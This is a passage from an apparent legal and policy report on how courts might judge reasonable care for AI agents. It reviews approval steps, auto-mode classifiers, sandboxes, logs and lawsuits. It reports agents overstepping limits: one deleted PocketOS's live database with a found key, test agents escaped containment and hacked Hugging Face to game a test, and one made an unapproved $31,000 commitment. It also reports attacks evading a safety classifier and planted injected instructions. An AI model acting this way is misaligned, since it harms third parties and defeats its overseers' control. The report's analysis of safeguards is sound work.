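| Person approves each deletion | 13.6% | $6,800 |
| Automated check | 89.0% | $44,500 |
| Both | 89.6% | $44,800 |

Adding the approval step to the automated check gains almost nothing, because the testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed. On these numbers, the approval step would not be worth $20,000, with or without the check. A step that interrupts people rarely and explains the risk might work better, although most testers missed the danger even early in a session.

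Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. In Anthropic's earlier data, new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. A separate model, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode, so at least two leading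 competitors now sell automated review as an alternative to asking a person.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

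Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, also found weaknesses. It built attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant approval requests fail. But he points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

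### Agents that browse, email and buy

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working after the user closes the app. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers to its Pro plan and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

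Users still have to approve purchases made through OpenAI's digital wallet by reviewing the items and the total, choosing a card, and confirming with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). They are probably less likely to approve such a request out of habit than a line of code, because it shows a price and requires more than a click. In a similar example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that the price of a television has dropped $300 since the user bought it and starts a refund request once the user approves.

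This arrangement may not last. Steele reports that OpenAI wants agents to have more control eventually. This makes commercial sense because an agent that finds a bargain at 3 a.m. is less useful if it must wait for its owner to wake up.

### Limited permissions and isolated environments

Limiting an agent's permissions works even when nobody is monitoring the agent. An agent that can read a customer database but not change it cannot delete the records, whatever its model outputs. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

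The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, illustrates the danger of broad permissions with a hypothetical. A company gives an agent that installs security patches broad permission to change files. An employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, destroying the evidence of who has been entering the network.

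Only 8 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' sample have documented limits on what their tools can do, and most of those 8 are consumer products. Nine of the 30 have no documented guardrails. Platforms for building agents generally leave it to customers to set limits. Users also loosen limits themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. Neither Anthropic's data nor the 30-agent study shows how tightly businesses restrict the agents they deploy.

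An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits the damage when an agent runs a destructive command. ChatGPT Agent, for example, runs in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents, mainly programming tools and browser agents, had documented isolation. Seven of the 13 business platforms described optional guardrails but no isolation. The study counted the sandboxes that sellers supply, not those that programmers set up themselves, just as Hand looked at the radios that tug owners supplied.

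Isolating an agent helps little when its job is to affect the outside world. The agent that cancelled the boiler repair needed to reach the repair company. An organisation can still start with tasks where mistakes matter less. According to IMDA, Singapore's government technology agency first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems, and barred the agents from using the most common protocol for connecting to outside tools.

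### Logs, monitoring and off switches

A log of an agent's actions can help a company notice a mistake before the agent repeats it, and it may be a claimant's only evidence of how the harm occurred. Ten of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' sample show users a detailed record of actions together with the model's visible reasoning. Six show a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs.

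A company may also keep logs without reading them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, so the important entries are hard to find. It recommends automated monitoring that pauses an agent when its behaviour looks unusual, and preventing agents from writing to their own logs. Neither Anthropic nor the 30-agent study measured how often deployers review logs, which a court would want to know if a company argued in its defence that it had been monitoring its agents.

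A stop control is more common. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way for users to pause or stop them, but four that work without supervision have none. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw an agent from use. A company could therefore be slow to stop a faulty maintenance agent, because doing so would also stop the agents answering its customers.

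Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, but they approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in only works if someone is present, and in the Singapore group's hypothetical, Alice was asleep when her agent broke into the cloud company's servers. IMDA recommends blocking an action by default when the person who should approve it cannot be reached, which would have prevented the break-in.

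### Testing and published safety documents

Testing before release can reveal an agent's mistakes while they still do little harm. In one exercise, Google and three Singapore government bodies had an agent fill in applications for social assistance, and it often included personal details the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it was given. When the testers planted harmful instructions on other websites, the agent sometimes followed them to arbitrary addresses.

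Public evidence of such testing is scarce. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and evidence of outside testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. HubSpot had a security firm test its agents but published neither the method nor the results. Some of the companies behind those 25 agents probably test them thoroughly and keep the results private.

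Half of the 30 agents come from developers that publish a general safety framework, such as Anthropic's policy on when it will release more powerful models. These frameworks mostly concern extreme risks, such as help with weapons, and a hospital could not use them to judge whether an agent might cancel appointments by mistake. A system card for the agent itself is more useful because it covers the agent's tools as well as the underlying model. Only four agents had one: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

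Publishing test results helps prevent harm by letting deployers avoid giving an agent tasks it does badly. The benefit is greatest on platforms where the customer writes the agent's instructions but cannot inspect the model.

### Agents that identify themselves

An agent can identify itself to the websites it visits or to the people it deals with. This helps a website refuse unwanted agents and helps an injured person find out whose agent caused the harm, but it doesn't prevent an agent from deleting the wrong file.

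Websites can recognise some agents by their user-agent string, a label that a browser sends with each request. Seven of the 30 agents have a published, stable label and a published list of the internet addresses they use. Six send a label resembling that of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with AI.

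Companies disagree about whether an agent working for a user should identify itself. Browser Use advertises that it can get past systems that block bots. Perplexity argued that an assistant fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant, and Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself. A website owner could hardly argue that disclosure was settled industry practice. Practice may change as agents get their own accounts. OpenAI plans to give each of its Dots agents an email address, which would at least let recipients know which agent had sent a message (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

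### Where the guidance agrees and conflicts

Singapore launched IMDA's framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than sixty companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The six agencies, including the NSA, an American intelligence agency, published their guidance on 30 April, according to an NSA press release (2026).

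The two documents agree on most of the practices above. Both recommend giving agents minimal access, testing them before release, introducing them gradually, logging and monitoring what they do, and getting a person's approval before high-impact or irreversible actions. An expert could use either to explain what careful deployment looks like. They disagree about how far to trust an agent and who decides when to ask for approval.

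The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Singapore's IMDA accepts riskier uses if the controls are strong enough. One of its case studies is an agent that pays a company's salaries. The human resources director authorises each monthly run and sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and specialised hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never sees the employees' bank details. A claimant harmed by a payroll agent could cite the Directorate's guidance to argue that the company should not have used an agent at all, and the company could cite IMDA's guidance in its defence.

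IMDA says that constant human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. It suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and lets users add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase. It counts sending messages and making payments as irreversible, so approval would cover a large part of what a personal assistant does. It also tells companies to check whether approval is working by tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer. Claude Code's 97% approval rate would be a warning sign on the first measure.

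The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agentic system, should decide when approval is necessary. Whether auto mode complies is arguable. Anthropic's engineers decided what kinds of action to block, and the classifier is separate from the agent, but the classifier is also a model that decides, case by case, whether a person is told about a command. The agencies allow automated approval where the stakes are moderate, with several agents checking one another, but they also want a person to approve every high-impact action, including deletion of critical records. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though in auto mode a user may have to recognise such a change without being asked about it.

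OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security flaws, has a list of the ten main risks for agents in 2026, which the agencies include in their further reading. The risks include attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of its tools, and people trusting the agent too readily. Because the list is organised by risk, it is better evidence that companies should have known about a danger than that they had settled on a particular precaution.

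NIST wrote its best-known guidance before agents came into wide use. The agencies refer readers to its AI Risk Management Framework and its advice on zero trust, the principle that a system should verify every request, including those from inside its own network. Neither specifies when an agent must stop and ask a person. In February 2026, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative that includes work on security and identity.

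### How close each practice is to a custom

Under the test from the case of the shattered bathtub door, a custom must be well defined, common in the same line of business, known, and aimed at the danger in question. Because of the "same line of business" requirement, the totals out of 30 are less precise than they look. A court might compare a browser agent only with other browser agents, and the sample has five. It might find none of the 30 agents comparable to a maintenance agent.

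Expert testimony about industry practice also depends on the date of the accident. The Index describes agents in December 2025, and Claude Code's default changed eight months later. For an accident in early 2026, an expert could fairly say that leading coding tools asked before running commands. For an accident that autumn, the expert would have to say that Claude Code, one of the largest, no longer did so by default.

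Approval before a payment looks closest to a custom, because browser agents and OpenAI's wallet both stop at the same easily identified point. The guidance broadly supports limiting permissions, but there are fewer documented examples, and companies have not agreed on what the limits should be. The table applies the court's test to each practice. It counts agents with public documentation, out of 30 unless otherwise noted.

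| Practice | Well defined? | Widespread? | Known in the trade? | Harm it is aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before payments | Yes | Partly: four browser agents ask before high-risk steps; OpenAI's wallet also asks | Yes | Wrong or fraudulent purchases |
| Approval before each edit or command | Yes, but automated checks are replacing it | Three agents, and declining | Yes | Destructive commands, though people miss most of them |
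| Limited permissions | In principle; no agreed limits | Eight agents | Yes | Deletion, leaks, hijacked agents |
| Isolated environments | Yes | Nine agents, mostly for coding or browsing | Yes, among makers of those tools | Damage to other systems |
| Activity logs | No; the detail varies | Ten detailed, six summarised | Partly | Repeated mistakes; also helps trace the cause |
| Monitoring and stop controls | Stop controls yes, monitoring no | Stop controls for 20; no count of monitoring by deployers | Stop controls yes | Errors that continue or spread, if someone is watching |
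| Testing before release | No | Unknown; no published internal results for 25 | Hard to discover | Depends on the test |
| Safety documents for the agent itself | Partly | Four agents | Yes, because they are public | Use of an agent for unsuitable tasks |
| Agent identification | No; methods compete | Seven agents with stable public labels | Yes, but disputed | Unwanted access and untraceable actions |

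## The first legal actions over harm done by AI agents

By early December 2026, no court had issued a reported judgment on whether a company had taken reasonable care in building or running an AI agent. The jury that found Tesla partly responsible for the Florida crash was judging a driver-assistance system. The closest decision came from a small-claims tribunal in Canada and concerned a chatbot.

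### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of getting a ticket, but linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applying the discount after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the discount.

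In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims mostly online, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. The tribunal held that Air Canada had to take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, whether on a web page or in a chatbot, and had not done so. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link, but the tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

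*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is of limited use on the standard of care. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never considered how often it made mistakes, how the airline had tested it, or what other airlines did. In a few sentences, the tribunal inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer. A claim against an airline that produced good test records would be harder to win, and the decision does not bind other courts. The claim also depended on Moffatt having relied on a statement. If an agent cancelled a boiler repair and the bookshop next door was damaged as a result, the shop would have no statement to rely on and would have to prove carelessness in some other way.

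### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software to car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude. By his account, the agent was doing routine work in a test copy of the system when it ran into a login problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database held by Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were stored in the same place. Rental businesses were without their recent bookings until Railway recovered the data.

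Crane criticised Cursor for safeguards that did not work and Railway for letting one request destroy a customer's data without confirmation. He wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but the public dispute is not known to have become a court case.

If it did reach court, every party could blame another. Cursor could say that PocketOS had left a powerful key where an agent could find it. PocketOS could say that it had created the key for a minor task and did not know how much the key allowed. Railway could say that it had accepted a valid key, and Anthropic that it had supplied only the model. The rental businesses, which chose only PocketOS among these suppliers, would have the most sympathetic claim. But they lost data and time, not physical property, so many American courts would limit them to claims under their contracts.

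Railway's position shows how a company's own practice can become evidence against it. Its chief executive said that the deletion went through an old route that lacked the delay in Railway's other tools, and that the company had since added one. American courts usually do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of carelessness, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. A claimant could still point to the delay in the other tools, which existed before the accident and showed that the precaution was practical.

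### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out, broke into Hugging Face's servers and accessed confidential information. According to the complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the agents were looking for data that would help them score better on the test. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It announced the incident on 21 July.

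The weeks before the attack matter most in judging whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the dates alleged in the same complaint. The complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by METR. It alleges that agents reached the internet by 26 May and took control of an internal system on 26 June, and that OpenAI took that system offline on 5 July, restarted the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

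The June takeover changes the probability of harm in Hand's test. Before it, OpenAI could argue that an escape was a remote possibility. Afterwards, the company knew or could have found out that agents had defeated part of the containment. The burden of preventing the next escape then included a longer pause in testing. A pause of several weeks is expensive for a company in a competitive race, but much of the expense is the loss of a commercial lead. A court might hesitate to weigh that loss heavily against a stranger's security.

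Three lawsuits followed in San Francisco Superior Court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the first. Four other nonprofits sued five AI companies in November, filing Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), and the state of California sued OpenAI four days later. None of the lawsuits includes a negligence claim, and none has led to a reported ruling.

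| | LASST | Four nonprofits | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | OpenAI |
| Legal claims | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer-crime statute | Unfair competition | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Remedy sought | Court order limiting OpenAI's conduct; no damages | Freeze on developing the most advanced models | Court order, civil penalties, surrender of profits |

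The claims do not include negligence because negligence compensates people for harm, and none of these claimants owned the servers. Hugging Face is the obvious party to bring a negligence claim, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting. California's Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, lets some outsiders ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice.

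ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm it attributes to ChatGPT, including a teenager's suicide. The state's claims include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability. The case concerns a chatbot's conversations, so even a ruling on reasonable care would bear only indirectly on agents. In September, Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight.

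### LASST's suit and the autonomy defence

In its complaint, LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else's system to be accessed. It also calls OpenAI's development methods unfair and criticises the company for running hacking tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST also objects to OpenAI giving agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. In LASST's view, a careful developer would therefore have kept its safeguards on, set tasks with legitimate solutions and not restarted the tests so soon.

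OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident but said that the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred one version of an obvious defence OpenAI could raise, that the agents did the hacking and nobody at the company told them to. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, enacted by a bill called AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

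Under the statute, companies can still dispute causation or foreseeability, argue that someone else was at fault, and raise other defences, so they are not liable for everything their agents do. A negligence claimant must also prove that the company fell below the standard of care. In the earlier example of the refrigeration agent, the company could not defend itself against the tenant by saying that the agent decided by itself to switch off the freezer, but it could argue that it had tested the agent thoroughly for six months and that no competent tester would have expected this failure.

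A defendant who says "nobody could have predicted what the agent would do" may be arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, which the law allows, or blaming the agent, which it forbids. Courts will probably distinguish the two by asking what the company did and knew beforehand. This would usually lead back to testing, monitoring and permissions, and so to the kind of industry practice that an expert can describe. The statute covers developers, businesses that modify a model and those that use it, but does not say how to divide a loss among them.

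It gives LASST less help with the word "knowingly", because taking away a defence does not prove an element of the claim. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", meaning they deliberately avoided learning the truth. Missing the warning signs through poor monitoring would be careless, but it would not meet that requirement. In that respect negligence would be easier for a victim to prove, because it would depend only on what OpenAI should have known.

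OpenAI's position also differs from Perplexity's in the Amazon case, where the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the person gaining access. OpenAI's agents were working on the company's own test, so there was no customer to treat that way. But the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a federal statute, and LASST relies on a state statute with different wording.

LASST must first show that it has standing to sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property, and LASST says it meets this requirement because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the break-in. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in a doctors' association's 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, as long as the organisation used the resources for its existing mission and not to prepare the lawsuit. OpenAI will probably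 ask which of LASST's hours went into preparing this lawsuit.

The order LASST wants may be too vague. It would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, through its agents or otherwise, and from engaging in unfair practices, which the law mostly forbids already. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it didn't specify what the company had to do, and OpenAI could make a similar objection. A more precise order would have to name precautions, such as how to isolate a test or when to halt one. The judge would then be writing something close to a standard of care for AI laboratories, even though the case includes no negligence claim.

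### California's suit

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and "ignored or missed" signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in a statement that OpenAI had tested "a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures" (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*).

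These allegations resemble those in a negligence complaint, since they describe a known danger, precautions that OpenAI allegedly omitted, and departures from its own rules. But the caption cites only the unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Part of the unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. If those assurances were false, it would not matter that competitors ran their tests the same way.

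A public nuisance claim alleges that a defendant has substantially and unreasonably interfered with something the whole public shares, such as clean water or, here, safe use of the internet. To decide whether an interference is unreasonable, courts weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. This resembles Hand's comparison, so they could also consider evidence about other laboratories' precautions. A finding for the state would not establish breach in someone else's later negligence case, but that claimant could use the documents and testimony from the state's case.

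The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. Counting one violation for each of 80 losses of control would bring the total to $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one for each Californian who read a misleading assurance, and a million had (an invented figure), the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it calls unlawful.

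According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI says that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. The state counters that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

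### Whether a shared problem is a defence

California has sued only OpenAI. The company's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge identified by "every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Incidents at other labs partly support his claim. Meta said on 6 August that one of its models had got on to the internet by itself and hacked another company, according to an Associated Press story carried by SHOOTonline, which mentions similar disclosures by Anthropic. The four nonprofits' complaint lists a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote data, both involving Anthropic's models.

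If Pusateri's point is about fairness, it will probably not help much in court, because a state can usually choose which company to sue first, even if others did the same thing.

Pusateri's description of a danger companies face is incomplete as an argument from common practice, because a custom is something companies do. Two railways can both have derailments without sharing a custom of track maintenance. To establish a custom, OpenAI would have to show that other laboratories ran similar tests with similar containment and monitoring.

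OpenAI could probably show part of this. Developers commonly test models with some safeguards removed, because testing a model that refuses to hack shows little about what it could do for a criminal who got round the refusals. The practice is fairly well defined and has a safety purpose, so it would be a good answer to the complaints from the state and LASST that OpenAI switched protections off during testing.

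The answer makes containment more important, however, and outsiders know little about how the laboratories contain such tests. The disclosures by Meta and Anthropic show that containment failed elsewhere too, but not that the companies took equal care. One may have noticed an escape within an hour, and another only after a call from the victim. To prove an industry practice here, OpenAI would need evidence from competitors, who might not welcome the request while they are also defendants in the nonprofits' suit.

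Pusateri's words could also help a claimant. If every major laboratory had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody foresaw it. If they identified it only afterwards, the statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have done in June, and OpenAI's own record would matter more. The state says that record includes nearly a decade of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

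In a negligence claim by Hugging Face, proof of a shared practice would be evidence for the jury, but it would not be conclusive. It would also be weak evidence of the kind that worried Posner in the barge case, because the laboratories chose how to run their tests, their competitors faced the same commercial pressure, and the companies whose servers were at risk had no say. A jury might decide that the whole industry had been too lax, as Hand did about the tugs without radios. Jurors would need expert help to judge the containment, but not to understand a decision to resume testing two days after shutting down a compromised system.

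The four nonprofits start from this shared problem and argue that all five companies should stop. They quote the companies' warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, among the practices the nonprofits call unlawful. On this view no available precaution is enough, so a court would have no industry standard to apply. No defendant had responded by mid-November. Judges are likely to be cautious about a request this broad, and refusing it would not mean that any company's testing was careful.

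### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

Regulators may define careful practice before any of these cases ends. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. If the investigation ends in settlements, the published complaints could guide other companies, as the agency's complaints did in data security. But the victims of the July break-in were mostly businesses, and the agency's power to act against unfair practices depends on substantial injury to consumers.

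Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models, the kind agents run on, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Any such fine would be a penalty for breaking the act rather than damages for negligence.

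The companies' best defence may be that the act does not apply. "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that some lawyers make this argument. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was running experimental models in a private test. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to leave the laboratory.

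The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The mention of development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The requirement applies most clearly to a model that a company already sells but is still testing, and less clearly to one that it has never released.

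## Whether courts will accept the agent industry's practice as reasonable care

None of the suits over the Hugging Face break-in includes a negligence claim, so for now lawyers can only predict how a court would judge an agent company's care. Most American courts treat industry practice as evidence of what care is reasonable and leave the decision to the jury. It is harder to predict how much weight jurors will give that evidence. They will probably weigh it differently when the plaintiff is a business that bought an agent than when the plaintiff is a stranger who never knew one was involved.

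### Why courts may defer

No American statute sets a general level of care for AI agents. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts to derive one from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and later judgements about which precautions were possible. Much of this material comes from the industry itself. Jurors who have never set up an agent will learn from expert witnesses what careful set-up involves, and many people with recent experience are employed by companies that build or use agents. A claimant without a good expert may lose before trial, as in *Howard*.

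Och expects defendants to argue that no settled standards existed at the time, that they followed prevailing practice, and that the claimant is judging them with hindsight. The first two arguments are hard to reconcile. If practice was too unsettled to guide a defendant, it was probably also too unsettled to count as a custom.

Choi finds a better reason for deference, which is that people have long disagreed over how to develop software. Little evidence shows that any one approach is clearly safer than the others, so a jury choosing between them might only be guessing. Even under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, Choi would not expect a developer to use cutting-edge research that few others had put into practice, so a company that keeps to established methods would get some protection without a special rule.

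The disagreement Choi describes exists over questions such as how to train or test a model. There is much less disagreement about basic controls on agents, since the Singaporean and Australian guidance both include minimal access, logging, and approval before irreversible actions. Choi also sees two reasons to expect more agreement: commercially successful AI systems use similar methods, and relatively few people build them.

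Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) recommends strict liability while AI is still new. Later, courts would apply a professional standard to work that requires discretion and on which experts disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where experts agree. Courts would therefore not defer to industry practice in the early years, when companies most want them to. Companies would also have a reason to keep disagreeing, because once they agreed on a basic precaution, a jury could judge them by it.

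The comparison with medicine has weakened too. AI companies would be asking courts to let industry custom set the standard of care, a privilege that doctors are starting to lose. The American Law Institute's 2024 restatement treats custom only as evidence of competent care.

### Why courts may look past industry practice

People harmed by an agent have often had no dealings with the company that ran it. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) gives the examples of a cyclist hit by a partly automated car and a patient whose doctor relied on AI. Herbosch would let them claim against both the developer and the deployer. Leaving the loss with them does nothing to prevent accidents, because they cannot avoid a system they don't know about. Posner gave the barge trade's custom less weight for a similar reason when the boat owners sued.

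Herbosch argues that useful AI can benefit people who never pay for it, for example by making the roads safer for everyone, and that full liability might discourage companies from building it. He suggests spreading some of the loss through insurance or public subsidy. His concern is reasonable for self-driving cars and drug research, but weaker for an agent that cancels repairs or tidies files, since most of the savings go to the company using it and its customers.

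Known failures also count against an industry's usual practice, because they make an accident look more likely and a precaution look less burdensome by comparison. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Answering a request for approval in the morning would have taken him a few seconds.

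After a story like that, a company that lets its agents make large commitments unasked can hardly say that nobody saw the danger. Och points out that a risk courts consider unforeseeable one year may be foreseeable the next. Hindsight can also mislead jurors, who hear about one disaster and not about all the tasks that agents finished without trouble. A defendant that has recorded how often its agent makes such mistakes can answer with those figures.

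Courts therefore seem most likely to defer to industry practice when a business customer complains about how a developer trained or tested a model, and least likely when a stranger complains that a company left out a simple control after similar accidents had become public.

### Whether a court can find out what the industry does

Relying on industry practice makes sense only if a court can learn what that practice is and how often it fails. Negligence law usually adapts to a new technology as accidents accumulate. People learn which mistakes a careful user avoids, and industries turn those lessons into customs. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) doubted that this would happen with AI, because companies keep their failures secret, the same tool behaves differently in different settings, and the technology changes before the law catches up.

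Secrecy is a particular problem for expert witnesses. An engineer from one company does not know how another company built or tested its model, and the code is of little use without the data. Judges in some criminal cases, including one where the defendant faced the death penalty, have refused to let defendants see software because its maker called it a trade secret.

Selbst wrote about tools that advise people, such as software that helps a doctor read a scan. These tools are valuable because they find patterns people miss, so a doctor often cannot tell a mistake from an insight. If the law excuses every mistake the doctor could not have spotted, injured patients will usually lose their lawsuits, even if the tool reduces the total number of injuries.

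His argument applies less well to an agent that deletes a live database. The mistake is obvious, and the claimant often doesn't need to explain why the model made it. The case can depend on who gave the agent permission to delete data, whether it had to ask first, and whether a backup existed. An expert can usually explain those facts without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Secrecy is still a strong concern for testing. Most agent companies publish no safety results, so a company that claims its testing was normal may be the only party able to describe what is normal. Differences between settings may matter less than in 2020, because several products can run on the same general-purpose model and may fail in similar ways. Cursor, for example, was running Claude when it deleted PocketOS's data. But change is now faster, as Claude Code's switch away from routine approval showed.

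### The assistant that broke in at midnight

A working group convened by Singapore's IMDA in 2026, which included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, tried to apply negligence law to a chain of companies. Its example was Alice, whose personal assistant breaks into a cloud company's servers while she sleeps. Company Y, which supplied the assistant, had warned in its terms that agents sometimes take unexpected actions and that users remain responsible for those actions.

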